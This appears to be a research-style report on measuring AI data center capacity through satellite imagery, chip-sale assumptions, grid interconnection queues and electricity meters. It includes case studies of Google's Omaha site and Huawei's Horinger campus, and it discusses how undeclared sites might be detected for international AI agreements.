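To convert IT power to a number of chips, an analyst needs to know which chips the building holds. Companies occasionally disclose this. Otherwise, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring and assumes that they began running one quarter after their sale. For example, a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 would hold Nvidia B200s, and a Google site that opened in early 2026 would hold a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power per chip, including overheads. With 100 megawatts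 of IT power, a 1,200-watt chip and a combined overhead factor of 1.74, the site has about 48,000 chips. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, that is about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

Google's Omaha site shows how much the answer depends on the chip. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow 1.7-fold and computing capacity 4.5-fold, so average power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. The difference is even larger between individual buildings, which all have the same estimated IT power. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Epoch AI's site totals for each date.

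| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 2.0 kW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 0.7 kW |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 0.26 kW |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 0.20 kW |

At the first building's ratio, 100 megawatts would hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents, and at the fifth's about 500,000. An observer who knows a site's exact power but not its chip generation could therefore misjudge its capacity in H100-equivalents by a factor of ten. In practice the opening date rules out most of that range, since a building from 2024 could not have opened with 2028 chips.

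Google could later replace the chips in the first building with the mix that Epoch AI assumes for the third, which would raise the first building's capacity from 40,000 to 111,000 H100-equivalents at the same power. The building might look the same from outside, so an estimate based on its original opening date would be too low by a factor of almost three.

The last two rows are much less certain than the others. Construction of buildings 4 and 5 had not begun in May 2026, and Epoch AI expects them because Google has cleared enough land. Epoch AI assumes that the fourth will take as long as the third did, one year and eight months from foundation to operation, and that the fifth will follow six months later. More than three-quarters of the projected 904,000 H100-equivalents depend on these two buildings.

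### Signs that a site is running

A finished building may stand empty for months while the operator waits for chips or a grid connection. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images much better for tracking construction than operations, since a completed site looks much the same in each image. Parked cars show that staff are present, but the staff might be installing servers.

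Moving fans are better evidence that a data center is operating. Satellite cameras typically record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning blade leaves colored fringes in the image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Chinese site, uses these fringes to date the opening of three buildings. Nine months later, condensed water vapor above one building's cooling towers suggested that the building was still running. Neither sign is enough to estimate a building's load. The fans may be running for a test, and a still image doesn't show their speed, which would indicate how hard the cooling was working.

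Drones can get closer, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to help decide whether a site is operational and identify its cooling and power equipment.

Thermal satellites don't need access to a site's airspace, but they show less detail. SatVu, a British company, launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish features 3.5 meters across. The Federation of American Scientists expects such images to show heat from roofs, chillers and substations at data centers, but it lists this as a subject for future research. Thermal images might eventually show how heavily a site is used, which ordinary images cannot.

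### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei is building one of China's largest AI data centers in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI measured it using satellite images, company disclosures and chip data, without the air permits that are so useful in the United States. The cooling equipment is dense enough for AI servers in the campus's western and southern zones but not in its northern zone, so Epoch AI leaves the northern buildings out of its AI estimate.

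Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that the AI buildings have up to 286 megawatts of IT power. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on the research, this covers four buildings, three of which were running. The substation could carry 304 megawatts, and the backup generators could supply 230. These are only rough checks on the estimate, because the substation also has to supply the cooling and the generators may cover only part of the load. Still, they fall on either side of the estimate, so it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two or three.

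The estimate of what is actually running is lower. Epoch AI gives the three operating buildings 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, and expects 216 megawatts once the fourth opens around the end of 2026. That is below 286 because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus (286 × 0.76 = 217). Satellite images can't show this occupancy rate. It is also an average for the whole zone, so Huawei's own racks may be fuller or emptier.

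Xataka reports that Epoch AI used Huawei's chip sales, adjusted for the delay between sale and installation, to infer that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. That works out to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 at Omaha. The usual rule of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore overstate the campus's computing capacity by a factor of two. Cottier and Bye conclude that it has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

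Newer chips do not always lower the ratio, either. The next building, expected in early 2028, should add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.6 kilowatts each. Epoch AI assumes the building will use Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and its figures imply that each 950DT is worth about half an H100, less than the 76% for the older 910C. The H100-equivalent measures only peak 8-bit speed, so it may understate what these chips can do for users.

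Construction in China also leaves some official records. A local government announced that the fourth building had passed its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI treated this as the end of structural work and assumed Huawei would need three more months to install the servers.

### How much of the world the method covers

When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the chips delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of the chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest figure is 46%, with a wide confidence interval because both the sites' capacity and the world total are estimates.

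Coverage is also very uneven. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a public display of the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were in China, and attributes this to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources. Sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss, and together they could hold a lot of computing capacity.

SemiAnalysis tracks far more buildings than Epoch AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a database of over 5,000 facilities outside China and more than 1,000 inside it. The paper estimates that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 and that China has over 24. These totals are not comparable with Epoch AI's, which include only sites with specialized AI hardware and count buildings with the same operator within about 10 kilometers as one data center. SemiAnalysis sells its database,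 so outsiders cannot check it building by building as they can Epoch AI's. According to the paper, published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. That is much larger than a 1.4-fold error at a single site. Everlyn and colleagues say the estimates differ partly because several of the largest landlords are not listed on a stock exchange and most of the primary sources are in Chinese.

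### Tenants, load and purpose

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number and type of chips and the power they consume are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that nobody can see chips through a roof, but defends the images as an independent check on construction and a source of broad capacity estimates. Epoch AI's later results support the Federation's position on power capacity, but they also support much of Heim and Pilz's objection, because the chip estimates for Omaha and Horinger come from sales records and assumptions about timing.

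Chip counts sometimes rely on the owner's statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry on Colossus 2 that concluded 110,000 Nvidia GB200s were running, partly because the turbines looked connected and partly because of Elon Musk's social media posts. The image could confirm that the site had power, but not that Musk's figure was correct.

Tenants are harder to identify than buildings. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of the Omaha site, even though Google owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips at a site with 221 megawatts of IT power in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia. The data center company VNET runs that campus, and the campus's cooling equipment would look the same with another tenant.

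Images cannot show utilization, either, because operators size the cooling for the hottest, busiest day.

Evidence of whether the chips train models or serve users comes from statements about the site. VNET has described its Ulanqab campus as handling requests related to training. Huawei's documents for Horinger describe servers designed mainly for training and inference, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably has many kinds of users. According to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report summarized by TechNode (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for inference elsewhere in Inner Mongolia and currently has no plans to train on them. At about half an H100 each, these chips would amount to roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as the three buildings Huawei has running at Horinger.

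## Finding data centers that nobody has declared

Epoch AI could measure Google's site in Omaha and Huawei's campus at Horinger because it already knew where they were. An undeclared data center is one that its operator has not reported to the authority doing the accounting, so an observer has to find it among all the other buildings in a country. The observer can miss it or mistake a hospital or factory for a data center.

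No public database covers all data centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so lists of known sites are only partly helpful. Google publishes a directory of its own sites, and services such as Data Center Map and Baxtel compile lists from permits and news, but their completeness and accuracy vary. A data center may be missing from these lists simply because nobody has looked for it.

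### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that a gigawatt-scale site is very hard to keep secret. Thousands of people from several organizations build it, and vetting them all is difficult. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. The cooling equipment is also easy to see because it has to stand outside. A rack of current AI servers uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 in an ordinary data center, and blowing air out of the sides of the building cannot remove that much heat.

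The Manhattan Project complicates the argument about workers. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and the FBI ran background checks on each of them. Soviet spies inside the project passed on its secrets, but the public did not learn of it until August 1945. A large workforce gives a foreign intelligence service many people to recruit, but it does not guarantee that the public finds out. The cooling argument is stronger because satellites can now photograph a site, which was impossible in the 1940s.

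How much a site stands out also depends on the country. The largest planned site Epoch AI knew of when it wrote would need 3.3 gigawatts, or about 9% of the UK's electricity but only 0.25% of China's.

Fast construction makes undeclared data centers harder to find. The Abilene site was due to take about two years to build, but xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. A search that photographed every place once a year would catch a project that short under construction only about a third of the time. Otherwise, observers would have to recognize the finished building.

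### From 10 megawatts down to a container

The Federation of American Scientists limited its satellite study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It warns that smaller data centers may be in existing buildings or city centers and lack clear visual signs. Koopmanschap and Barten examine three smaller sizes to find where detection fails.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, removes its heat through rows of tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. Both make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. The size of the towers is a better clue than their presence, because 3% is still up to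 30,000 buildings in every million, and the towers on other small buildings tend to be compact rooftop units.

Manufacturers' standard designs for 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 megawatt, use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same boxes. About 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers, and these buildings account for 19% of commercial floor space.

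A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts and fits in a 12-meter container, with outdoor condensers like those of ordinary commercial air conditioning. Packaged air-conditioning units of this kind serve 43% of US commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but they photograph the same exterior, so their images also can't reliably distinguish the site's cooling equipment from ordinary air conditioning.

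Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection gets much harder below that size. They say that if operators deliberately concealed their facilities, nobody could rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Clymer's classifier

The 10-megawatt limit is based on one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program detected every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed the only four below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

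Four small sites are very little evidence, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is harder to judge without knowing how many sites it covers. With 20 sites, for example, a classifier that misses one site in seven would still score 100% about one time in 20.

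Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They argue that it is enough to show that a 10-megawatt site can be detected, but not to establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that open research does not.

### What each find costs in false alarms

Whether a country-wide search is practical also depends on how often the classifier flags an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten give no such rate for Clymer's program, so the rates below are assumptions. The calculation itself is simple:

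- False alarms per find = (ordinary buildings searched × false-alarm rate) ÷ (data centers present × detection rate)

Koopmanschap and Barten take their estimates of the number of data centers from *Compute at Scale* (2023), an industry study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Pilz and Heim estimated, with 70% confidence, that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and they put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. They thought the first range was probably too low because it misses company-owned data centers and Chinese facilities.

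The table also assumes that a worldwide search for 10-megawatt sites would cover one million ordinary buildings, because it can skip small ones. It assumes ten million for smaller sites, which is probably too few, since the United States alone has millions of commercial buildings. The last two rows assume that the observer has already excluded every declared data center.

| What the search looks for | Number present | Ordinary buildings | Detection rate | False alarms per find, at a 1% rate | At a 0.1% rate |
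|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any data center above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 1 million | 100% | 8 to 30 | 0.8 to 3 |
| Any data center above 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 10 million | 50% | 7 to 20 | 0.7 to 2 |
| Any data center above 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 10 million | 5% | 67 to 200 | 7 to 20 |
| Undeclared sites above 10 MW | 10 | 1 million | 100% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Undeclared sites of 1 MW | 100 | 10 million | 50% | 2,000 | 200 |

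The first two rows give similar results because small data centers are much more common than large ones. Searching for small sites produces more false alarms per find mainly because the classifier misses more of them, as the third row shows, and because more ordinary buildings resemble them. Flagging every building with packaged air conditioning would give a false-alarm rate of 43% if such buildings were as common worldwide as in the US. Even if it caught every data center, it would produce 140 to 430 false alarms for each one.

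A search for undeclared data centers produces many more false alarms per find because so few of these sites exist. If there were ten large ones among a million ordinary buildings, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 10,000 ordinary buildings even if it found all ten. An analyst could check many of the flagged buildings with sharper images. At $500 each, 10,000 images would cost $5 million, which a government could easily afford but a small research group could not. Sending inspectors to 1,000 buildings for each find would be much harder.

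A second signal would reduce the false alarms. If unusual electricity use also flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, and the two signals were independent, only one building in 10,000 would trigger both, and the 10,000 false alarms would drop to 100, or ten for each undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power consumption as independent, but their examples suggest the two overlap. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have chillers like those of a 1-megawatt data center, and large ones also use power around the clock. Combining the signals would therefore remove fewer false alarms than multiplying the two rates would suggest.

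Most of the data centers the search finds are not AI data centers. US energy statistics identify 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10.3 gigawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts, and these can look much like AI data centers to a utility. *Compute at Scale* also counted data centers of all kinds. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a model that sorts known data centers by their likely AI use, based on what operators have disclosed about their infrastructure. Because few operators disclose AI work, the model treats the other sites as unlabeled instead of assuming that they do none. Its scores are used to decide which sites to examine more closely, and are neither calibrated probabilities nor estimates of how much of a site's electricity goes to AI.

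### A fleet of small sites

A size limit for single sites works better for training than for inference, because a provider can divide inference among many sites. One hundred sites of 1 megawatt each would hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Depending on their chips and software, they could generate roughly 3 to 15 trillion tokens a day, and the higher figure is about what Google's customers use directly. Each site would be smaller than the largest one that Clymer's classifier missed.

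A fleet gives the observer more chances to find a site. If the observer has a 3% chance of finding each site, independent of the others, the chance of finding at least one of the hundred is 95%. One confirmed site could prove that an operator broke an agreement, and its purchase records might lead to others. But the observer would expect to find only three sites, leaving 97% of the capacity uncounted. The chances may also not be independent, since a search that misses one site will probably miss others with the same design.

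Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call monitoring inference difficult because a verifier would have to know about every copy of a deployed model. One approach they consider promising is to use strong security to keep a model's parameters from leaving a data center, and then monitor that data center closely. This could work for a model whose developer cooperates, but not for one that anyone can already download.

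They also recommend relying mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain, with searches for secret data centers as a supplement, because hidden sites may be hard to detect and distributed training could let many data centers act as one. The case for tracking chips is stronger for inference, because the hundred small sites in the example need as many accelerators as one large site would. Tracking would still miss any chips already sold that nobody can trace to an owner, perhaps a million H100-equivalents.

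### Human sources and intelligence services

Whistleblower programs and interviews can reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. Scher and Thiergart consider both likely to be effective and say they have strong precedent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that suppliers' public statements and private documents could also help reveal a hidden site, because data centers need many specialized components besides chips. It recommends combining such leads, along with satellite images and social media posts, with inspections of suspect sites.

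Information of this kind is also scarcer for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that these sites employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. But a fleet of a hundred sites would still need suppliers, landlords and installers, so a source at a company that serves many of the sites could reveal much more than a source at any one of them.

Intelligence services could also place sensors near a suspect building to pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors, its noise, or electromagnetic emissions from the computers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this as a way to confirm a suspicion, because the sensors have to be close to the site. Monitoring network traffic looks less promising, because the heavy communication in a training run stays inside the data center, and the text an inference site exchanges with its users takes up little bandwidth. At around 150 billion tokens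 a day, a 1-megawatt site would send out roughly 60 megabits of text per second, which an ordinary office connection can carry. Images, video and long documents from users would increase the traffic.

*Espionage in Our AI Future*, a 2026 article published by the CIA, makes a more general case for human sources. It argues that they will matter more because AI will make technical intelligence cheap and fill the information environment with noise and disinformation. It does not address how well human sources would do at finding data centers.

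Any estimate of how much computing capacity a state could hide from all these methods together is largely a judgment. The AI Futures Project published *Additional research for Plan A* to accompany a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, assuming that the United States also carries out its side competently. This range would be 40,000 to 560,000 of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents that probably existed in September 2026. The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

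## Grid connection requests and electricity meters

Before a data center can take power from the grid, someone has to tell a utility where it is and how much power it will draw, even if the site appears on no public list. This usually happens years before the site opens. After that, a meter records what the site uses. The utility can therefore compare planned and actual load, which is impossible from satellite images. Only fragments of the connection requests and meter readings are public.

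### From first inquiry to full power

Texas is a good example because its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), publishes its connection procedure and monthly totals. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) covers sites with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more.

A developer typically begins by asking the local utility how much power it could supply and when. The developer then submits a formal interconnection request, which gives the site's peak demand, the requested start date and, under rules that took effect in December 2025, a schedule of planned load increases. The utility passes the request to ERCOT, then studies whether the grid could carry the new load in normal conditions and after a fault. If another large project nearby commits first, the utility may have to repeat the study.

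Once ERCOT approves the studies, the customer has 180 days to sign its agreements, provide financial security and tell the utility to start building the connection. ERCOT checks that live measurements from the site are working before it allows energization, when power first flows. The load then increases in steps according to the schedule, and ERCOT must approve in writing any step that depends on a new transmission line.

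| Step | What the utility and ERCOT learn | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Rough location and size | Nothing |
| Request | Exact site, peak demand, start date, type of load | More megawatts in a statewide total |
| Studies | How the site's equipment behaves, which grid upgrades it needs | The megawatts move to "under review", then to "approved" |
| Agreement and security | Who has committed money | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
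| Energization | The date, and live power draw | The megawatts move to "approved to energize" |
| Ramp-up | Actual load against the schedule | Combined monthly peaks for all large sites |

Outsiders rarely learn a customer's name from grid connection requests. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) breaks projects down by utility but merges small categories so that nobody can identify a customer in a group of fewer than five. In *ERCOT Update*, a presentation to a Texas Senate committee, ERCOT chief executive Vegas (2026) said that individual status reports would go to the utilities and that customers would look up their own projects in a private portal.

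Some developers name their own projects. Galaxy, a digital-asset company that also builds data centers, announced the size and status of five projects in Texas totaling 4.2 gigawatts. But Galaxy holds the electricity contracts and includes the cost of power in what it charges its clients, so even the utility's records would list Galaxy and not necessarily the company whose models run on the site.

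Grid connection requests give about two years' warning or more. *Large Load Update* (Henry), a note from the Texas reliability organization, reports that in late 2025 most projects in the state's queue aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028, and some gave dates as late as 2031. One of Galaxy's projects received ERCOT's approval in January 2026 and should energize in 2028. Satellite images can give just as much warning and also show the site's location. Google began clearing land in Omaha about two and a half years before its first building there opened.

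Small sites skip this process. Before December 2025, it also covered sites of 20 megawatts or more next to a power plant, but the new rules exempt all sites below 75 megawatts. A 74-megawatt site could hold roughly 40,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents. A hundred 1-megawatt sites would look to their utilities like ordinary commercial customers.

### Why the Texas queue is five times larger than the grid's record peak

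The Texas queue grew from just under 72 gigawatts of requests in late 2024 to about 226 a year later. *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025) reported that data centers made up 73% of the later total. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes a jump in April to a batch of requests from one utility, Oncor. By August the queue had reached 474 gigawatts across more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centers. Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 gigawatts.

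The world's supply of AI chips is another reason to doubt the total. If data centers account for 90% of the 474 gigawatts, they would have enough power for about 330 million H100-equivalents, at a kilowatt each plus 30% for cooling and losses. That is around eight times the world's probable stock in September 2026. The stock has been doubling every nine months, so it could reach 330 million around the end of 2028, but data centers in Texas would then need all of it to use that much power.

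Developers request more grid connections than they intend to use because they don't know which utility can deliver power first. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* describes them filing the same project with several utilities and keeping every option open until one works out. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the same in Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), and adds that utilities, grid operators and regulators all know the numbers are inflated. If every developer filed each project with three utilities, the total requested would be three times the planned capacity, even if they intended to build every project.

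Other applicants don't plan to run a data center. POWER Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid*, a commentary by an executive at the data center operator Flexential, says that land brokers, private equity funds and shell companies secure a place in the queue and wait for a buyer, because land with a grid connection is scarce. Many have no control of the site and no signed customer. Flexential competes with these applicants for power and would benefit from having fewer of them, but Borenstein and the utilities describe much the same problem. Shell companies also make applicants harder to identify, since an unfamiliar name could belong to a speculator or to a subsidiary of a hyperscaler. ERCOT can tell some of these apart through a sworn form, included on its *Large Load Integration* page, for applicants that rely on an affiliated company to qualify.

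Until the December 2025 rules, a project could also stay in the queue easily, because it had no deadline to energize once its studies were complete.

### The August 2026 pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers seeking connections in Texas. ERCOT responded the same day by halting Batch Zero, its first group study of large loads, and pausing approvals to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that the pause had ended. A separate pause on environmental permits ran from September to mid-November, and some news stories confused the two. Abbott's successor may extend the grid pause. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who beat him in the November election, campaigned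 on keeping approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. The start dates in developers' connection requests are therefore less reliable than before.

The audit produces better information than the queue, though mostly for the state. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) describes a survey of about 130 questions, including who owns each project, that went to 247 sites requesting at least 75 megawatts and 214 requesting between 25 and 75. By early November ERCOT had received responses for 93% of the projects. It said it would keep individual answers confidential, so the public does not have the ownership details that ERCOT now holds for most of the large data centers proposed in Texas.

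In September ERCOT also sorted the projects that had applied to Batch Zero. It provisionally placed 204 projects (66.4 gigawatts) in its top class, where they keep their requested capacity in the study, and 158 projects (127.9 gigawatts) in a class that will share whatever capacity remains. It excluded 373 projects (302.2 gigawatts). Applicants can dispute these decisions, so the totals will change. The table also includes other Texas figures.

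| Measure of large loads in Texas | Date | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the queue | August 2026 | 474 |
| Both classes accepted into Batch Zero | September 2026 | 194 |
| Top class only | September 2026 | 66 |
| Approved to energize | March 2026 | 9.0 |
| Highest combined load in a month | March 2026 | 3.8 |

The last figure is less than 1% of the first, but this ratio isn't a success rate. More than half of the queue arrived in the eight months before August, so most of these projects have had no time to be built.

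### How many requests become data centers

Analysts and utilities have estimated what share of requested capacity will materialize, but the boom is too recent to test their estimates. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 1,066 gigawatts of requests across the United States and expected utilities to commit to serving about 28%, according to TechRadar. Utilities had already firmly committed to serving 12%. Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, expected 22% of a 65-gigawatt pipeline to materialize. ERCOT put 13% of the capacity it sorted in September in its top class. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that an observer should divide the capacity in a raw queue by about four to eight.

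Exelon later began to require agreements that commit customers to provide credit, promise revenue and pay for any shortfall. The load that it rated as highly probable then fell from 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 11 in the second quarter of 2026, and its wider pipeline fell from about 43 to 25. Some developers may have moved to other utilities instead of giving up. Still, the fall in highly probable load suggests that a request without a signed agreement is weak evidence even when the utility considers the project likely.

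Some utilities and states also use fees and long contracts to shorten their queues. ComEd, Exelon's utility in Chicago, charges $1 million to anyone seeking 50 megawatts or more. That is about the price of 32 H100s in 2025, so it may deter a land broker but not a hyperscaler. Ohio's terms cost much more. Large customers there commit for 12 years, and new data centers pay for at least 85% of the electricity they said they would use. Virginia has introduced 14-year contracts. HPPR's *Xcel proposes new rate scale for data centers* (2026) reports that state regulators approved 29 special tariffs for large loads in 2025, with 77 more pending in 36 states.

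These rules make contracts more informative, because a developer that asks for 100 megawatts and uses 40 would have to pay for 85. Borenstein notes that large companies can bear the risk of a long commitment more easily than small developers, and that Google was the first to accept the Ohio terms. A hyperscaler might rationally pay for capacity it may never use, so a signed contract is good evidence that the company has the money but weaker evidence of how much power it will use.

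### What the meter records

An electricity meter measures the energy that passes through a site's connection. Meters for large customers usually store a total for every 15 or 30 minutes, which gives the average power over that interval but doesn't show faster swings. For example, a site that takes 20 megawatt-hours in 15 minutes has drawn an average of 80 megawatts.

These readings are visible to the customer, its utility, and any retailer or grid operator that needs them for billing. Anyone else generally needs the customer's consent or a legal power to demand them. Most details of data centers' energy use count as proprietary business information, according to a Wired report cited by the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) reports that nine of 50 facilities replied to a voluntary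 federal pilot study of their energy use. A standard contract that Texas regulators proposed in November 2026 would require large customers to disclose energy and water data and let officials audit them.

Three different numbers often appear as a site's "load":

- Contracted load is the maximum that the customer has arranged to draw.
- Peak load is the highest reading in a given period.
- Average load is the energy used in the period divided by the number of hours.

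A site's rated or approved capacity can be far above the power it draws. Vercellino and colleagues' simulated 1-megawatt site never drew more than 0.80 megawatts and averaged 0.53 at 60% utilization, so multiplying 1 megawatt by the hours in a year would overstate its electricity use by almost 90%. The gap is even larger at real sites in Texas. ERCOT had approved 9,042 megawatts to energize by March 2026, but the sites' individual monthly peaks added up to only 3,883, or 43%. (The slides date the peaks to March 2025, which looks like a misprint.) Some of the approved sites had not opened, and others were presumably still adding equipment.

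A utility that knew what was in a building could estimate how busy it was. In the simulation, average power rises in an almost straight line:

- Average power = 0.13 megawatts + 0.67 megawatts × utilization

A reading of 0.35 megawatts would therefore mean 33% utilization. If the operator had installed only half of the servers, both terms would halve, and the same reading would mean 85%. A meter reading alone cannot distinguish a building full of lightly used servers from a half-empty one whose servers are heavily used. It also cannot separate the electricity use of tenants who share a connection, as Galaxy's clients might.

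### Flat load as a marker

Meters could also help to find undeclared sites if data centers used power in a distinctive way. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the pattern usually proposed, a high load that hardly changes between day and night, unlike that of most commercial buildings. The Texas figures are consistent with this pattern, since the highest combined load in the month was 3,801 megawatts, 98% of the sum of the individual peaks. The combined peak would be much lower if the sites' demand rose and fell at different times. But the ratio would also be high if they all peaked together, and ERCOT's figure mixes data centers with other large loads.

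Many other customers have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among those that draw 10 megawatts or more around the clock. An investigator could exclude most of these by hand, because the plants are large, few and well known. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to exclude. The 137 US mining sites in the Energy Information Administration's 2024 count average 75 megawatts, the size at which ERCOT's process begins. A mine is a building full of computers that need constant cooling, and an operator could replace its mining machines with AI servers while keeping the same grid connection.

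Responses to electricity prices may help distinguish miners from inference providers. Miners commonly switch off when electricity becomes expensive, since they lose only the coins they would have mined, while an inference provider would lose its users. But this difference may shrink. ERCOT now lets data centers join the Batch Zero study as loads that it can turn down when the grid is short of power, and PJM, the largest US grid operator, plans to require new large users to either bring their own generation or limit their use at such times.

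At 1 megawatt, the buildings that could be mistaken for a data center include cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, as well as the hospitals, hotels and supermarkets that already complicate a search by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a 100-kilowatt data center has no distinctive power signature.

Flat load is probably a better marker of training than of inference. The Congressional Research Service cites a test in which eight GPUs training a model for eight hours were 93% busy on average. Demand for inference depends on when people are awake, so a site that serves one region could have a daily cycle much like an office's, and a search for flat loads would miss it. A provider can smooth the cycle by serving other time zones or saving less urgent work for the night, but a hidden operator that knew about the search could leave the cycle in place to avoid detection.

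### Power generated on site

All of this assumes that the power comes through the utility's meter. For a site with its own generators, the meter shows only the difference:

- Metered load = site load − on-site generation

A 100-megawatt data center that generates 80 megawatts itself looks like a 20-megawatt customer to the utility. One that generates all its own power without a grid connection has no interconnection request or utility meter.

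Data centers with their own power sources are becoming common in the United States. The Trump administration has encouraged developers to build them, and the data company Cleanview counted at least 46 data centers that take this approach, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. They average 1.2 gigawatts each, as much as the Stargate campus in Abilene, so most of that capacity must still be planned or under construction. In Texas, according to Global Energy Monitor, nearly half of the gas power plants under construction will supply data centers without connecting to the regional grid. Meta has arranged for 813 modular generators at its site in El Paso. A developer in New Mexico proposes 2,880 megawatts for a single project, more than the generating capacity of the main utility in the center of the state.

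Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a relatively simple way to hide from electricity monitoring at any scale, and they note that policies encouraging off-grid power could make its use look normal. It does leave other evidence, such as the photographs and permits that documented the turbines at Colossus in Memphis. Companies may also announce turbine deals, as Boom Supersonic did when it agreed to supply 29 turbines to Crusoe for $1.25 billion.

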